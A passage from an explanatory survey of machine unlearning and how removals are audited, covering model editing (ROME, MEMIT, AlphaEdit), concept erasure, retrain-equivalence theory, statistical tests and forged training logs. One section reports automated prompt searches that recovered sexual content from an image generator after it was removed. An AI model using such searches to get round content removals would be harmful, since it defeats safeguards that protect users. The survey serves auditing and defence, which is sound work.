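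Given a list of candidate subjects that included the right ones, the attack identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects when 10, 50 or 100 facts were edited at once. The original answers were harder to recover, because the attacker also has to work out what the edit said about each subject. With 100 MEMIT edits, the original answer was among the top 20 candidates for 74% to 81% of the CounterFact facts and 42% to 65% of the zsRE facts.

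The attack needs both sets of weights. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloaded the earlier version has both. The earlier version still contains the fact, so the edit doesn't leak anything they couldn't already have extracted. But it does reveal which facts to look for, and a list of people who asked for removal is itself sensitive.

An observer who sees only the two versions' outputs does less well. In the same experiments with 100 edits, comparing outputs identified 43% to 96% of the subjects, depending on the model, method and dataset.

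Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use the attack to check that an update changed what the developer said it changed. That would be useful evidence that an edit took place, but not that the fact is gone, since the difference [−1, 0] is the same whether or not a second route exists. Their proposed defence, which protects the people behind the requests, would also undermine this check. It mixes decoy subjects into the weight change while keeping the change's effect on the edited keys, and they prove that nobody can detect the disguise from the structure of the change alone.

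### Damage from repeated edits

Removal requests keep arriving, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Suppose the first edit to the two-key layer left W = [0, 1], and a second edit must map the key (1, 1) to 0. The ROME formula gives W = [−0.5, 0.5], which maps the second key to exactly 0 but the first key to −0.5 instead of 0. Solving for both edits together gives W = [0, 0], which maps both keys to 0.

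The same thing happens in large models. The MEMIT paper inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. When MEMIT made all the edits together, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the edits one after another, the model gave the new answer for 21.0%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found a similar gap on Llama 3 8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while editing in one batch still worked at 10,000. They derived a sequential update that keeps a running total of the edited keys and produces the same weights as one large batch, apart from rounding errors. They also proved worst-case limits on how much the weights can grow. The limit rises linearly with the number of edits for methods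 that ignore earlier edits, logarithmically for methods that only try to preserve them, and not at all for the new update.

AlphaEdit was meant to prevent such damage by restricting each change to directions that the preserved keys don't use. In theory, this leaves the layer's output for those keys unchanged. But *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the unused directions from a limited sample of keys, so the protection is only approximate and unintended changes to the output build up over many edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices that support general abilities. Protecting those directions preserved much of the model's ability through as many as 20,000 edits.

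The usual tests of an edit can miss damage to a model's general knowledge. In *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in sequence and then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Editing with AlphaEdit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.8% to 27.5%, and editing with MEMIT left Mistral 7B at 24.3%. All the edits still counted as successful, and the standard check on neighbouring facts looked normal.

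MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B seemed to be the exception, with an MMLU score of 60.5%. Anand then tested that model on unedited facts, giving it a mix of correct, outdated and deliberately misleading documents to consult. Its accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 59.2% before editing. The test was harsh, since every question came with conflicting documents, but it revealed a loss that barely showed in the MMLU score. Retraining a model without one fact should not make it worse at judging documents about others, so this kind of side effect counts against a removal claim even when the target fact no longer appears.

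### Erasing a concept from activations

Another family of closed-form methods removes a whole concept, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. The best known, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023), has a proved guarantee, unlike ROME.

Write x for the activations at some layer and μ for their average. LEACE replaces x with

x − A⁻¹ · P · A · (x − μ)

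where A rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and P picks out the directions that then correlate with the concept. Afterwards, no coordinate of the activations has any correlation with the concept. Among all linear adjustments that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change.

If the activations have no correlation with the concept, no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same answer. This holds for any convex loss, such as the usual −log p.

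A non-linear classifier may still detect the concept after LEACE. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 when the concept is absent, and is −1 or 1 equally often when it is present. Its average is 0 in both cases, so it has no correlation with the concept and LEACE leaves it unchanged. Squaring the coordinate then identifies the concept every time. Even a simple cutoff works better than chance. If the concept is present half the time, guessing "present" whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5 is right 75% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the expected loss rather than the number of correct guesses.

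The guarantee also applies only where the developer makes the adjustment, and only as far as the sample used to estimate the correlations represents the inputs the model will receive. Earlier layers still compute the concept, and someone with the weights can read it there. Patil and colleagues distinguish between removing information from the activations for a given input and deleting it from the weights. A retrained reference model might not have zero correlation, since a model that never saw labels for a concept can still have activations that correlate with it.

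### Closed-form edits of image generators

Image generators turn a prompt into a list of numbers that guides the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE; Gandikota et al., 2024) edits the matrices that multiply those numbers, using a least-squares formula much like MEMIT's. For example, a developer can map an artist's name to a neutral phrase so that prompts containing the name no longer produce that artist's style.

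After a closed-form edit, other words may still produce the removed content. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) used three automated prompt-search methods to attack a generator from which UCE had removed sexual content. The attacks never succeeded with 100 queries, so an audit that stopped there would have reported a perfect removal. With 10,000 queries, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and the success rate was still rising.

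They propose a certificate to replace such open-ended searches. It puts a 99%-confidence upper limit on how often the generator produces the concept when someone varies the prompt's numerical form within a chosen neighbourhood. One classifier checks that each variation still expresses the concept, and another checks the resulting image. The limit is the sum of the measured failure rates, the error rates of both classifiers and an allowance for sampling.

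UCE used the same formula to remove similar concepts from two related generators, but the limits depended heavily on the model and the concept. On SD-Turbo, the limit averaged 5% for celebrities and 49% for hateful, sexual and violent content. On the larger SDXL-Turbo, it averaged 51% for celebrities.

The certificate limits only an average over the chosen neighbourhood, so it doesn't limit what one carefully chosen prompt can do. In 4 of 36 comparisons, covering six removal methods, real attacks succeeded more often than the certified limit. Mansi and colleagues explain that the successful prompts were barely coherent and lay outside the directions their method had explored. The samples also came from variations on 600 prompts per concept, with about 230 samples per prompt for the text stage, so they provide less evidence about other prompts than their number implies.

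The low limits also need checking. The sampling allowance alone takes up 4 percentage points of the 5%, which leaves about 1 point for all failures and classifier mistakes combined. In the paper's worked example, on violent content, the two classifiers' error rates added up to 27 points. The classifiers may be far more accurate on celebrities, but an auditor would want to see the separate figures.

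### Checking an edit against its equation

An auditor who has the new weights, the key and the intended value can check a ROME edit with one multiplication. The history of ROME's own code shows how little a correct result guarantees. Researchers had noticed that a single edit sometimes destroyed a model, leaving it to repeat one word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the failures to the released code, which didn't compute the published formula. It used the averaged key k in some places and the key of the plain prompt, k₀, in others:

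change in W = (v − Wk₀) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

Multiplying this change by k₀ still gives exactly v − Wk₀, so the edit meets its target for the plain prompt. But if the two keys barely overlap, the denominator is close to zero, which makes the change very large. In the two-key layer, take k = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.1, 1), with a target of 0. The original weights return 1.1 for k₀, the change is [−11, 0], and the new weights are [−10, 1]. The new weights return 0 for k₀, as intended, but −10 for k.

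Using the published formula stopped the sudden collapses. After 5,000 edits in sequence to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, up from 62.4% with the faulty code. The edits still caused slower damage. The score on neighbouring facts was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when the researchers made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

Both versions of the code solve their equation, but only one leaves a working model. The equation specifies what one layer returns for one key. It has no term for other routes to the fact, the training records the model learned it from, or the model's other abilities, so solving it doesn't verify anything about them.

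## Is a retrained model a reliable standard, and do the tests accept it?

Auditors keep using a retrained model as the reference because neither solving an edit's equation nor getting a low score on questions about a fact can show that the fact is gone. Using this reference assumes that an update could match a retrained model and that an honestly retrained model would pass the tests. Recent work has found exceptions to both assumptions.

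### The order of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, each with its own data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* whether a method that doesn't know the order of the stages can match the retrained reference. They studied local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Examples are plain gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term.

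The two-step training run used earlier to explain MAGIC shows the difficulty. Each step moved a single weight θ, which started at 0, halfway towards one record. Training on 4 and then 10 left θ at 6, but the opposite order would have left it at 4.5. Retraining without the 10 gives 2 in either case, so the two models have the same target.

Suppose a developer now unlearns the 10 by gradient ascent, with a step size that makes θ's distance from 10 grow by 10% per step. After four steps, the model trained on the 10 first is at 1.95, almost exactly right, but the model trained on it last is still at 4.14. After seven steps, the model trained on it last reaches 2.21, but the other has overshot to −0.72. No number of steps suits both models, and the developer can't work out which number to use from the weights and the forgotten record alone.

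Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than records. Each training stage minimises the squared error on its data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Two models go through the same two stages in opposite orders, and Δ₀ is the difference between their weights. Both then take t steps of gradient ascent on the same k forgotten records. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the weights, so subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels the labels and leaves

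Δ(t) = (I + M)^t · Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) · XᵀX

where I is the identity matrix, X holds the forgotten inputs and η is the step size. M has no negative eigenvalues, so ascent never shrinks the difference between the models. The difference grows in the directions that the forgotten inputs use and stays the same in all others.

The theorem turns this into a statement about predictions. On a test set of m inputs, with m at least k, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is eventually at least

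(σ² · ‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

Here PΔ₀ is the part of the original difference that lies in the directions the forgotten inputs use, σ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions, and ρ is a positive growth rate that depends on M. In the one-weight example, ρ is 0.1. Since the bound grows exponentially, the two models must eventually differ too much for both to be within a fixed tolerance of the same retrained model.

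The exponential growth matters less in practice than it may seem to. Gradient ascent on a squared error eventually moves almost any model away from every fixed target, whatever its training history, but developers stop long before that. They need to know whether the order of training makes a difference within the few steps they take.

### Four orders, one forget set

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, answering questions about TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal data was the forget set. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusal stage first, second, third or last and keeping the other three in a fixed order. Retraining without the refusals would use the same three stages in the same order each time, so the four versions of each model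 share one retrained reference.

The table shows how far the average log-probability of the refusals fell in Llama 3.1 8B after one pass of unlearning. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

| Position of the refusal stage | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
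| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the refusal stage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The one-weight model behaves the same way. It fits the 10 better when it was trained on it last, so the gradient is smaller and each step changes the weight less. The order also affected side effects: in the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on school mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some versions of the smaller Llama models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but still diverged, so testing a model beforehand may not show how it will respond.

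In a smaller experiment, the training order also affected whether unlearning generalised. The researchers taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 requests, along with a refusal, in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one wording. In four orders, only that wording became less likely, while in the other two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. An auditor who found that the method also suppressed paraphrases in one model therefore couldn't assume it would do so in another model trained on the same data in a different order.

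These experiments show that the four versions can't all match their common reference, but they don't measure how far each one is from it. They also cover only local methods, as the paper excludes methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods. Those exclusions include most of the better-performing methods described so far. Yu and colleagues conclude that, when training has several stages, an unlearning method can't use only forget-set gradients, work without the training history, and match the retrained model all at once. The theorem doesn't apply if a developer gives up any one of these properties. The retrained model remains a well-defined standard, but some low-compute methods can't reliably match it.

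### Tests that reject honest retraining

A two-sample test can compare updated models with retrained ones directly. It checks whether samples from the two could have come from the same distribution. The test measures the difference between the samples, then pools them and splits them at random many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, tried this on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with ten random photographs as the forget set. They tested four simplified unlearning methods: fine-tuning; pruning, which removes weights; selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set; and training on the forget set with random labels. They also tested models retrained from scratch without the ten photographs, some with half as many steps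 and others with a different batch size.

The table gives the share of tests that rejected each one. The test in the middle column tolerates differences up to ε = 0.1, where ε is defined as in a certificate with δ = 0.

| Model | Two-sample test | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 100% | 10% | 100% |
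| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The exact two-sample test, using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance, rejected everything, including both kinds of retrained model. With the tolerance, it always rejected models retrained with half the steps and never rejected the random-label method. The test is statistically correct, because those retrained models do differ from the reference, but the difference comes from the training settings, not the ten photographs.

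A test that rejects models retrained with a different procedure doesn't help an auditor much, even though it fits the definition of the retrained reference as a model trained with the same procedure. A company that honestly retrains may well use newer settings, and an auditor may not know the old ones exactly. Ribero and colleagues suggest that a better test would check whether the updated model matches any model trained without the forget set, whatever the procedure. They call constructing such a test an open problem.

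### Nearer to the retrained model or the original?

The researchers instead use a three-sample test, which adds samples from the original model. The null hypothesis is that the updated model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original, and an update fails only when the samples give significant evidence against that. Both kinds of retrained model passed every time, as did the random-label method, while fine-tuning, pruning and SSD always failed. The researchers caution that their implementations were too simple to rank the methods.

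Showing that an updated model is closer to the retrained model than to the original is much weaker than showing that it is equivalent to the retrained model. Suppose a model's behaviour were a single number, with the retrained model at 0 and the original at 1. An update that lands at 0.45 would pass the closeness test even though almost half of the difference remains. An update that lands at −2 would also pass, because it is 2 away from the retrained model and 3 away from the original, but it is twice as far from the retrained model as the original was. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) shows that an update to a logistic regression model can move it further from the retrained model when the forget set and the retain set are correlated, because raising the loss on one also disturbs the other.

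The test also passes an update unless the samples provide significant evidence against it, so a bad update can pass when there are too few samples. An auditor who wants positive evidence would have to reverse this default and require the samples to show that the update is nearer to the retrained model, preferably by a stated margin.

*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), Google's public account of the three-sample test, argues for the test partly on the grounds that a model can never perfectly forget data unless it retraces every step of its training. The theorem of Yu and colleagues doesn't establish this, because it covers only methods restricted to forget-set gradients. The better argument for the three-sample test is that, in the table, the two-sample test rejects models that are clean by construction.

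### Using several retrained models

Retraining more than once gives an auditor a range instead of a single target. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class of photographs from a CIFAR-10 classifier and retrained ten reference models with different random seeds. They compared the models' activations just before the output layer, using six measures of similarity. The spread among the retrained models gave a normal range for each measure. An updated model failed a measure if it fell outside that range in at least 95% of 10,000 resamplings, and showed no sign of failure if it fell outside in at most 5%.

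As a check, they ran the test on another retrained model that was not one of the ten. It showed no sign of failure on five measures, and the result on the sixth was inconclusive, with the model falling outside the range 18% of the time. Of seven unlearning methods, six failed all six measures and the seventh failed four. This is better evidence than a comparison with one retrained model, because the normal range includes run-to-run variation. That variation comes only from random seeds, though, so the test might still reject a model retrained with different settings.

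The usual output tests gave very different results. The retrained model and several of the updated ones got none of the forgotten class right. A membership attack scored 26.3% on the retrained model, 4.9% after SSD and 4.2% after a method called Amnesiac. If a lower membership score is better, as researchers often assume, both methods would beat retraining.

A difference in activations doesn't prove that forgotten information survives either, because an update can also change activations by damaging the network. Yong and colleagues therefore also ran a relearning test, in which they trained each model on five examples of the forgotten class until it recognised 90% of that class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. Models updated with SSD reached it in 25 to 35 epochs in all three runs, which suggests that they had retained useful information about the class.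 Models updated with Amnesiac didn't reach it in any of three runs, though their activations were among the furthest from the retrained models'. Their mismatch therefore seems to reflect damage more than surviving information.

### Variation between updated models

Updated models vary between runs too, often more than retrained ones do. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds for each task and ran each unlearning method ten times on each classifier (*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, 2025). Researchers commonly train one model and repeat only the unlearning, which hides the variation from the original training.

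If σ²(train) is the variance between original models and σ²(unlearn) is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model, then the average over I original models with J unlearning runs each has variance

(σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn) / J) / I

Repeating unlearning on the same original model reduces only the variance between unlearning runs. For UNSIR, a method that disrupts the forgotten class with artificial noise and then repairs the rest of the model, the variance in forgotten-class accuracy averaged 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. Ten unlearning runs on one original model therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten original models gives 2.5. Estimating the method's average accuracy to within one point would take about 184 original models with three runs each.

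Training on random labels, by contrast, gave almost the same forget accuracy every time. SSD is deterministic when its code works as intended, so it looks perfectly stable when repeated on one model. Across original models, however, its forget accuracy had an average variance of 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. Lanyon and colleagues had to correct the public SSD code to see this, because an error biased the scores used to choose which weights to shrink.

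A published result from one original model may therefore say little about how the method will perform on the model a company actually has.

### A membership test that failed a retrained model

Auditors often conclude that a removal worked when a membership test can't tell the forgotten records from records the model has never seen. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that this conclusion depends on choosing the right comparison records, and that auditors can use a retrained model to check that choice.

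They fine-tuned two language models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on 1,000 records, including a forget set of 200, and retrained from the same starting point on the other 800. Their membership score for a record was its loss divided by its loss under the model before fine-tuning. They measured how well this score separated the forgotten records from the comparison records, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and values near 0 or 1 mean the groups are easy to tell apart. Before judging any unlearning method, they required the retrained model to fall between 0.45 and 0.55 on this scale.

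On scientific abstracts from the ArxivMIA benchmark, the retrained models scored 0.474 and 0.473, so the comparison was usable. On book excerpts from BookMIA, they scored 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen, so an auditor using that benchmark would have rejected a model that had never trained on the forgotten records.

The benchmark labels records "member" or "non-member" by whether a model probably saw them in pretraining, and the two groups come from different books. Fine-tuning on 800 member records probably changed the model's loss on other member records, including the forgotten ones. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with unused member records, Qwen's score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and tried it only on Qwen, so the result supports their explanation for that model but doesn't settle it for the benchmark. A check on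 the models before fine-tuning hadn't revealed the mismatch, because both benchmarks then scored about 0.46.

Their audit required more than passing the membership test. The loss on the forgotten records had to move at least half as far as retraining moved it, while the loss on retained records could move by no more than a fifth of that distance. Perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss, could rise by at most 10% on retained and fresh text. One model had to meet all these conditions at once.

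To see how much the loss moves when nobody deletes anything, they ran controls:

| Control | Records deleted? | Movement on ArxivMIA | Movement on BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning again with a new seed | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Ordinary update with 200 new records | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retraining | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining, then an ordinary update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Retraining with a new seed barely changed the average loss on the forgotten records, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the effect of retraining here. Ordinary maintenance removed nothing, but it shifted that loss by up to 13% of the change that retraining produced. An auditor who compares a model from before a deletion request with one from months later could mistake some of that shift for deletion.

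On ArxivMIA with Llama, retraining passed the whole audit for all three seeds. None of the tested settings of three unlearning methods passed. These methods included NPO with retain training and a method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Weak settings of the alternating method changed the model too little, and strong ones badly damaged it. Four of its seven settings had an average membership score close to chance and would have passed an audit that tested only membership, but all four raised perplexity on retained text at least 12-fold.

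Averages also hid failures by individual models. At one setting, the averages over three seeds met the conditions for loss and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. The audit therefore evaluates each model separately. Its results cover only small models with low-rank adapters, and the limits of 0.45 to 0.55 are a practical choice that does not prove equivalence. But the check on the retrained model is easy to use elsewhere because it requires no new theory, and it can rule out a bad test before anyone relies on it.

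### Thresholds that retraining cannot meet

Yang and Yeung (2026) ran the same kind of check on the tests they propose in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught invented facts to nine small language models from five families, in 45 combinations of model and random seed. Each combination had a reference model trained on the same material without the forget set.

They had planned to accept an update if it passed three tests. The first compared forgotten facts with facts the model had never learned. The second required the loss on retained facts to be at most 0.5 nats (natural-logarithm units of loss). For the third, they retaught the updated model the forgotten facts and checked whether its loss on other material had returned to within 0.5 nats of the original model's.

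The retrained reference passed all three tests in only 1 of the 45 combinations. It usually passed the comparison with unlearned facts, but it met the retained-facts threshold in only 11 combinations and the relearning threshold in 7. Even the original model, before any unlearning, exceeded the 0.5-nat limit on retained facts in 41 combinations, because it had not learned the invented facts well enough to meet it. The low pass rate among updated models, 3 of 820, therefore mostly reflects the thresholds rather than the unlearning methods.

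A threshold can also conflict with the standard by requiring too much forgetting. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives how large ε must be for an update to have a given error on the forgotten records and still count as equivalent to retraining. Suppose retrained models get 10% of questions about the forgotten records wrong and a developer wants the updated model to get 50% wrong. With δ = 0, a certificate lets the error rise by a factor of at most e^ε, so ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6. The developer therefore cannot meet that target and also guarantee ε = 1.

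Yang and Yeung then measured how much retrained models differ from each other. They rebuilt the reference three times for one model in each family and compared the loss on individual facts. In the median family, the gap was at most 0.93 nats for 90% of facts. At that gap, one retrained model gives an answer about 2.5 times the probability that another gives it. Across families, this 90% limit ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, and the highest value corresponds to a factor of about 19. A test on single facts with a tolerance tighter than these gaps would often reject one retrained model for not matching another.

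With thresholds reset to allow for this noise, 38 of the 820 updated models passed, in 15 combinations. Of the 38 models, 29 came from the Qwen family, where the noise was greatest. With the smallest family's tolerance applied to all, only 4 passed. The test has to allow for run-to-run variation, but this makes it easier for models with noisy training to pass, because their accepted range is wider. An auditor would have to measure the noise, and might also set a limit above which the test is treated as inconclusive.

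### Familiar wordings and too few controls

A common criterion compares the updated model's predictions with the retrained reference's only on wordings used in training and unlearning, so it can miss retained knowledge. Yang and Yeung tested updates that looked adequate by this criterion on new paraphrases. The loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was, on average, 2.82 nats lower than on facts the model had never learned, which makes the right answers about 17 times as likely. Methods that train on particular texts, such as gradient ascent and NPO, tended to suppress only the wordings used in that training. Methods that changed the weights more directly generalised better to paraphrases but did more harm to retained facts.

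They use those new paraphrases to compare the forgotten facts with controls, which are facts the model never learned. For each fact, they subtract the base model's loss from the updated model's loss, then rank the differences. The base model had learned neither the forgotten facts nor the controls. If the differences tend to rank lower for the forgotten facts than for the controls, the updated model retains some information about the forgotten facts.

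At first this test used four forgotten facts and four controls, and it rejected none of the 820 updates. It could not have rejected any, however much the model remembered. The four forgotten facts can occupy the eight positions in 70 ways, all equally likely if the model has truly forgotten them. The strongest evidence against forgetting, with all four at the bottom, would therefore occur by chance once in 70 times, or 1.4% of the time. That would be significant at the 5% level for one update. But the researchers were testing up to 20 updates at once, and to keep the overall chance of a false rejection at 5%, the strongest result has to have a probability of at most 5%/20, or 1 in 400.

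With 16 controls there are 4,845 possible arrangements, so the most extreme result has a probability of about 0.02%. The same test then rejected 498 of the 820 updates. Each added control requires only a few more questions to existing models. With m forgotten facts, n controls and K updates, the number of arrangements has to be at least K/0.05. An auditor can check this condition before running anything, and if it fails, a report of "no evidence of retained knowledge" is uninformative.

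In a final check on wordings kept sealed until then, the 16-control test accepted the retrained reference in 44 of 45 combinations and rejected the original model in all 45. Few of the tests described so far have comparable figures for both kinds of error. But passing the test doesn't establish equivalence, since only 28% of the updates that passed were demonstrably within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level. Because the test uses only outputs, it also often accepted a model whose scores for the forgotten answers had been artificially lowered.

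The test also needs control questions whose answers are as hard to guess as the forgotten facts would be after retraining. On TOFU, a model retrained without the forgotten authors has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the questions about them, because it learns the style of the answers from the remaining authors. Newly written control questions have a loss of about 8. The test rejected all 16 updates for every seed, and even proper forgetting would not have closed this gap in loss. Yang and Yeung prove that when retained data lets a model reconstruct a forgotten fact, this kind of test can't find the right threshold without a retrained model.

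### Numbers that change while the weights stay the same

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales activations by a running mean and variance, so even the published accuracy of a retrained or updated model can depend on more than its trained weights. The training program collects these statistics from the data it processes, without gradient steps. A retrained model's statistics come only from retained data. An updated model may keep the original model's statistics or have a mixture collected while its weights were changing.

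Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, audited 263 models that other researchers had released, after confirming that each reproduced its published results. They left the trained weights unchanged and recomputed the statistics using retained data. They did this ten times for 221 of the models, with a different sample each time. In 47, accuracy on the forgotten data rose by more than 1.2 percentage points, the margin they took from the typical spread between seeds in the main release.

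For example, one benchmark accepts an update if accuracy on the forgotten data and on test data differ by at most 5 points. One model's gap was 4.1 points as released and 5.7 after the recalculation, so it went from passing to failing. Shen and Li found 14 candidates for such reversals, in both directions. Of the 14, twelve remained when they started from the published figures, and four were larger than the change that recalculation causes in models with nothing removed. Two met both conditions and held in all ten repetitions. Recalculation therefore does change verdicts, but rarely. Among 45 models that Shen and Li trained to be close to the limit, 20 moved noticeably, but none switched between passing and failing.

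The shift occurred because stale statistics had distorted the measurement, so it was not evidence of a failed removal. Shen and Li tested whether the old statistics still contained traces of the forgotten data by adding forgotten records to the data used for the recalculation. Even with all of them included, accuracy on the forgotten data changed by only 0.057 points on average. The shift was largest in models whose statistics had drifted furthest from what their current weights would produce.

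A method's average shift was a poor guide to the shifts in its individual models. In one group of 45 models, the average shift was below the margin the researchers set for a shift that matters, but 8 models exceeded it. The findings don't extend to current language models, which use kinds of normalisation that store no running statistics. For image models, Shen and Li recommend that developers publish their accuracy figures together with the data and image processing used to calculate the statistics. These details matter because correcting an error in Shen and Li's own first recalculation cut the largest average shift for any method in the main release from 5.02 points to 2.47.

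## What can an outside auditor establish without trusting the developer?

Calibrating a test against retrained models requires the developer's data, code and cooperation, but a regulator or a person whose records are involved has to allow for the possibility that the developer did nothing. Developers have a motive to skip the removal, because retraining is expensive and the records may have improved the model. What an outsider can establish depends on what the developer is required to hand over.

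### The same weights from different records

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a developer who keeps the old model and claims to have retrained it. A training step uses only the average gradient over a batch, so different batches can produce the same update. Suppose each step moves a single weight halfway towards the batch average. A batch of 2 and 10 averages 6, and so does a batch of 5 and 7. If someone asks the developer to remove the 10, the developer can keep the weight and claim that the step used 5 and 7, which would have produced the same result. Weights that match those of a retrained model therefore don't show that the developer retrained it.

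A training log can't prove that a model was trained without a particular record, because the developer could alter the log. It lists the saved weights, the batch for each step and the settings, so an auditor can repeat any step and check that it leads to the next saved weights. Different hardware rounds differently, so the auditor has to tolerate a small error. A developer could keep all the saved weights and, only where a batch contained the record, list a different batch instead. The altered log passes if each replacement batch gives nearly the same step as the original.

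Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacements probably exist when batches are large. If the gradients of single records have a total variance of σ², the average over b records has a variance of σ²/b. That average lies within ε of the overall mean with probability at least

1 − σ²/(bε²)

and two averages that both do so lie within 2ε of each other. With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the probability is at least 90%. But the developer needs a replacement at every step that used the record. Over 100 steps the guarantee falls to 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, and it takes batches of about a million records to bring it back to 99%.

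In their experiments on a small network for handwritten digits, the replacements worked much better than this bound suggests. With batches of 1,000 images, a replaced step produced weights about 0.000001 from the recorded ones. At the learning rate of 0.01, one image contributed only 0.00001 times its gradient to a step. An auditor whose tolerance exceeds that contribution can't tell whether the image was in the batch. The researchers tested only individual steps and did not produce a complete altered log.

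Thudi and colleagues conclude that removal is a property of the process that produced the model, so a developer can only offer auditable evidence of having run a particular algorithm. They also call the usual definition of approximate unlearning incorrect, which goes too far for definitions that compare distributions. Even if someone could reach the same weights without training on a record, ordinary retraining with random batches may be very unlikely to produce them. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could choose batches to reproduce the whole distribution, but doing so would depart from the procedure that defines the retrained reference. Their argument shows that weights can't prove removal, but it doesn't invalidate the retrained reference as a standard.

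### How rare are the coincidences?

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible records could stand in for a given one. A stand-in is a record whose gradient lies within ε of the original's. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of stand-ins shrinks in proportion to ε, and once ε is small enough, in proportion to ε^d, where d is the number of features in a record. For smooth losses in general, they prove a bound that scales as

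ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is, roughly, the number of directions in which a record can change with little effect on the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times tighter shrinks the bound 10,000-fold. The same scaling holds for batches.

If the data distribution is non-degenerate (roughly, not concentrated on a thin part of the space), a randomly drawn record is almost never a stand-in. Dixit and colleagues infer that a dishonest developer would have to use unnatural records, which an auditor could find with statistical tests on the logged batches. They also cite Baluta and colleagues, who found exact imitation of a training run unrealistic because tiny rounding errors grow during training, and Suliman and colleagues, who found that replaced batches usually cause larger errors than ordinary hardware differences do.

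Thudi and colleagues assume that the auditor tolerates some fixed error and that the developer chooses the batches freely, while Dixit and colleagues assume a very small tolerance and data that fill the input space. Handwritten digits don't fill it, since many pixels near the edge are black in nearly every image, and real datasets often contain near-duplicates. Even if replacement batches are rare, a developer who searches for one is more likely to find it than someone who picks batches at random. A set of 255 records contains about 2.7 × 10^17 different batches of ten, and the replacements in the experiments of Thudi and colleagues consisted of ordinary digits that a test for unnatural records would be unlikely to flag. The rarity result therefore helps an auditor who has the full log and can repeat its steps with a tight tolerance, but not one who has only the weights.

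### From outputs to internal activations

Gulati and Wunder distinguish three levels of access, each including the one before: the released model's outputs, the models from before and after the update, and their weights and gradients.

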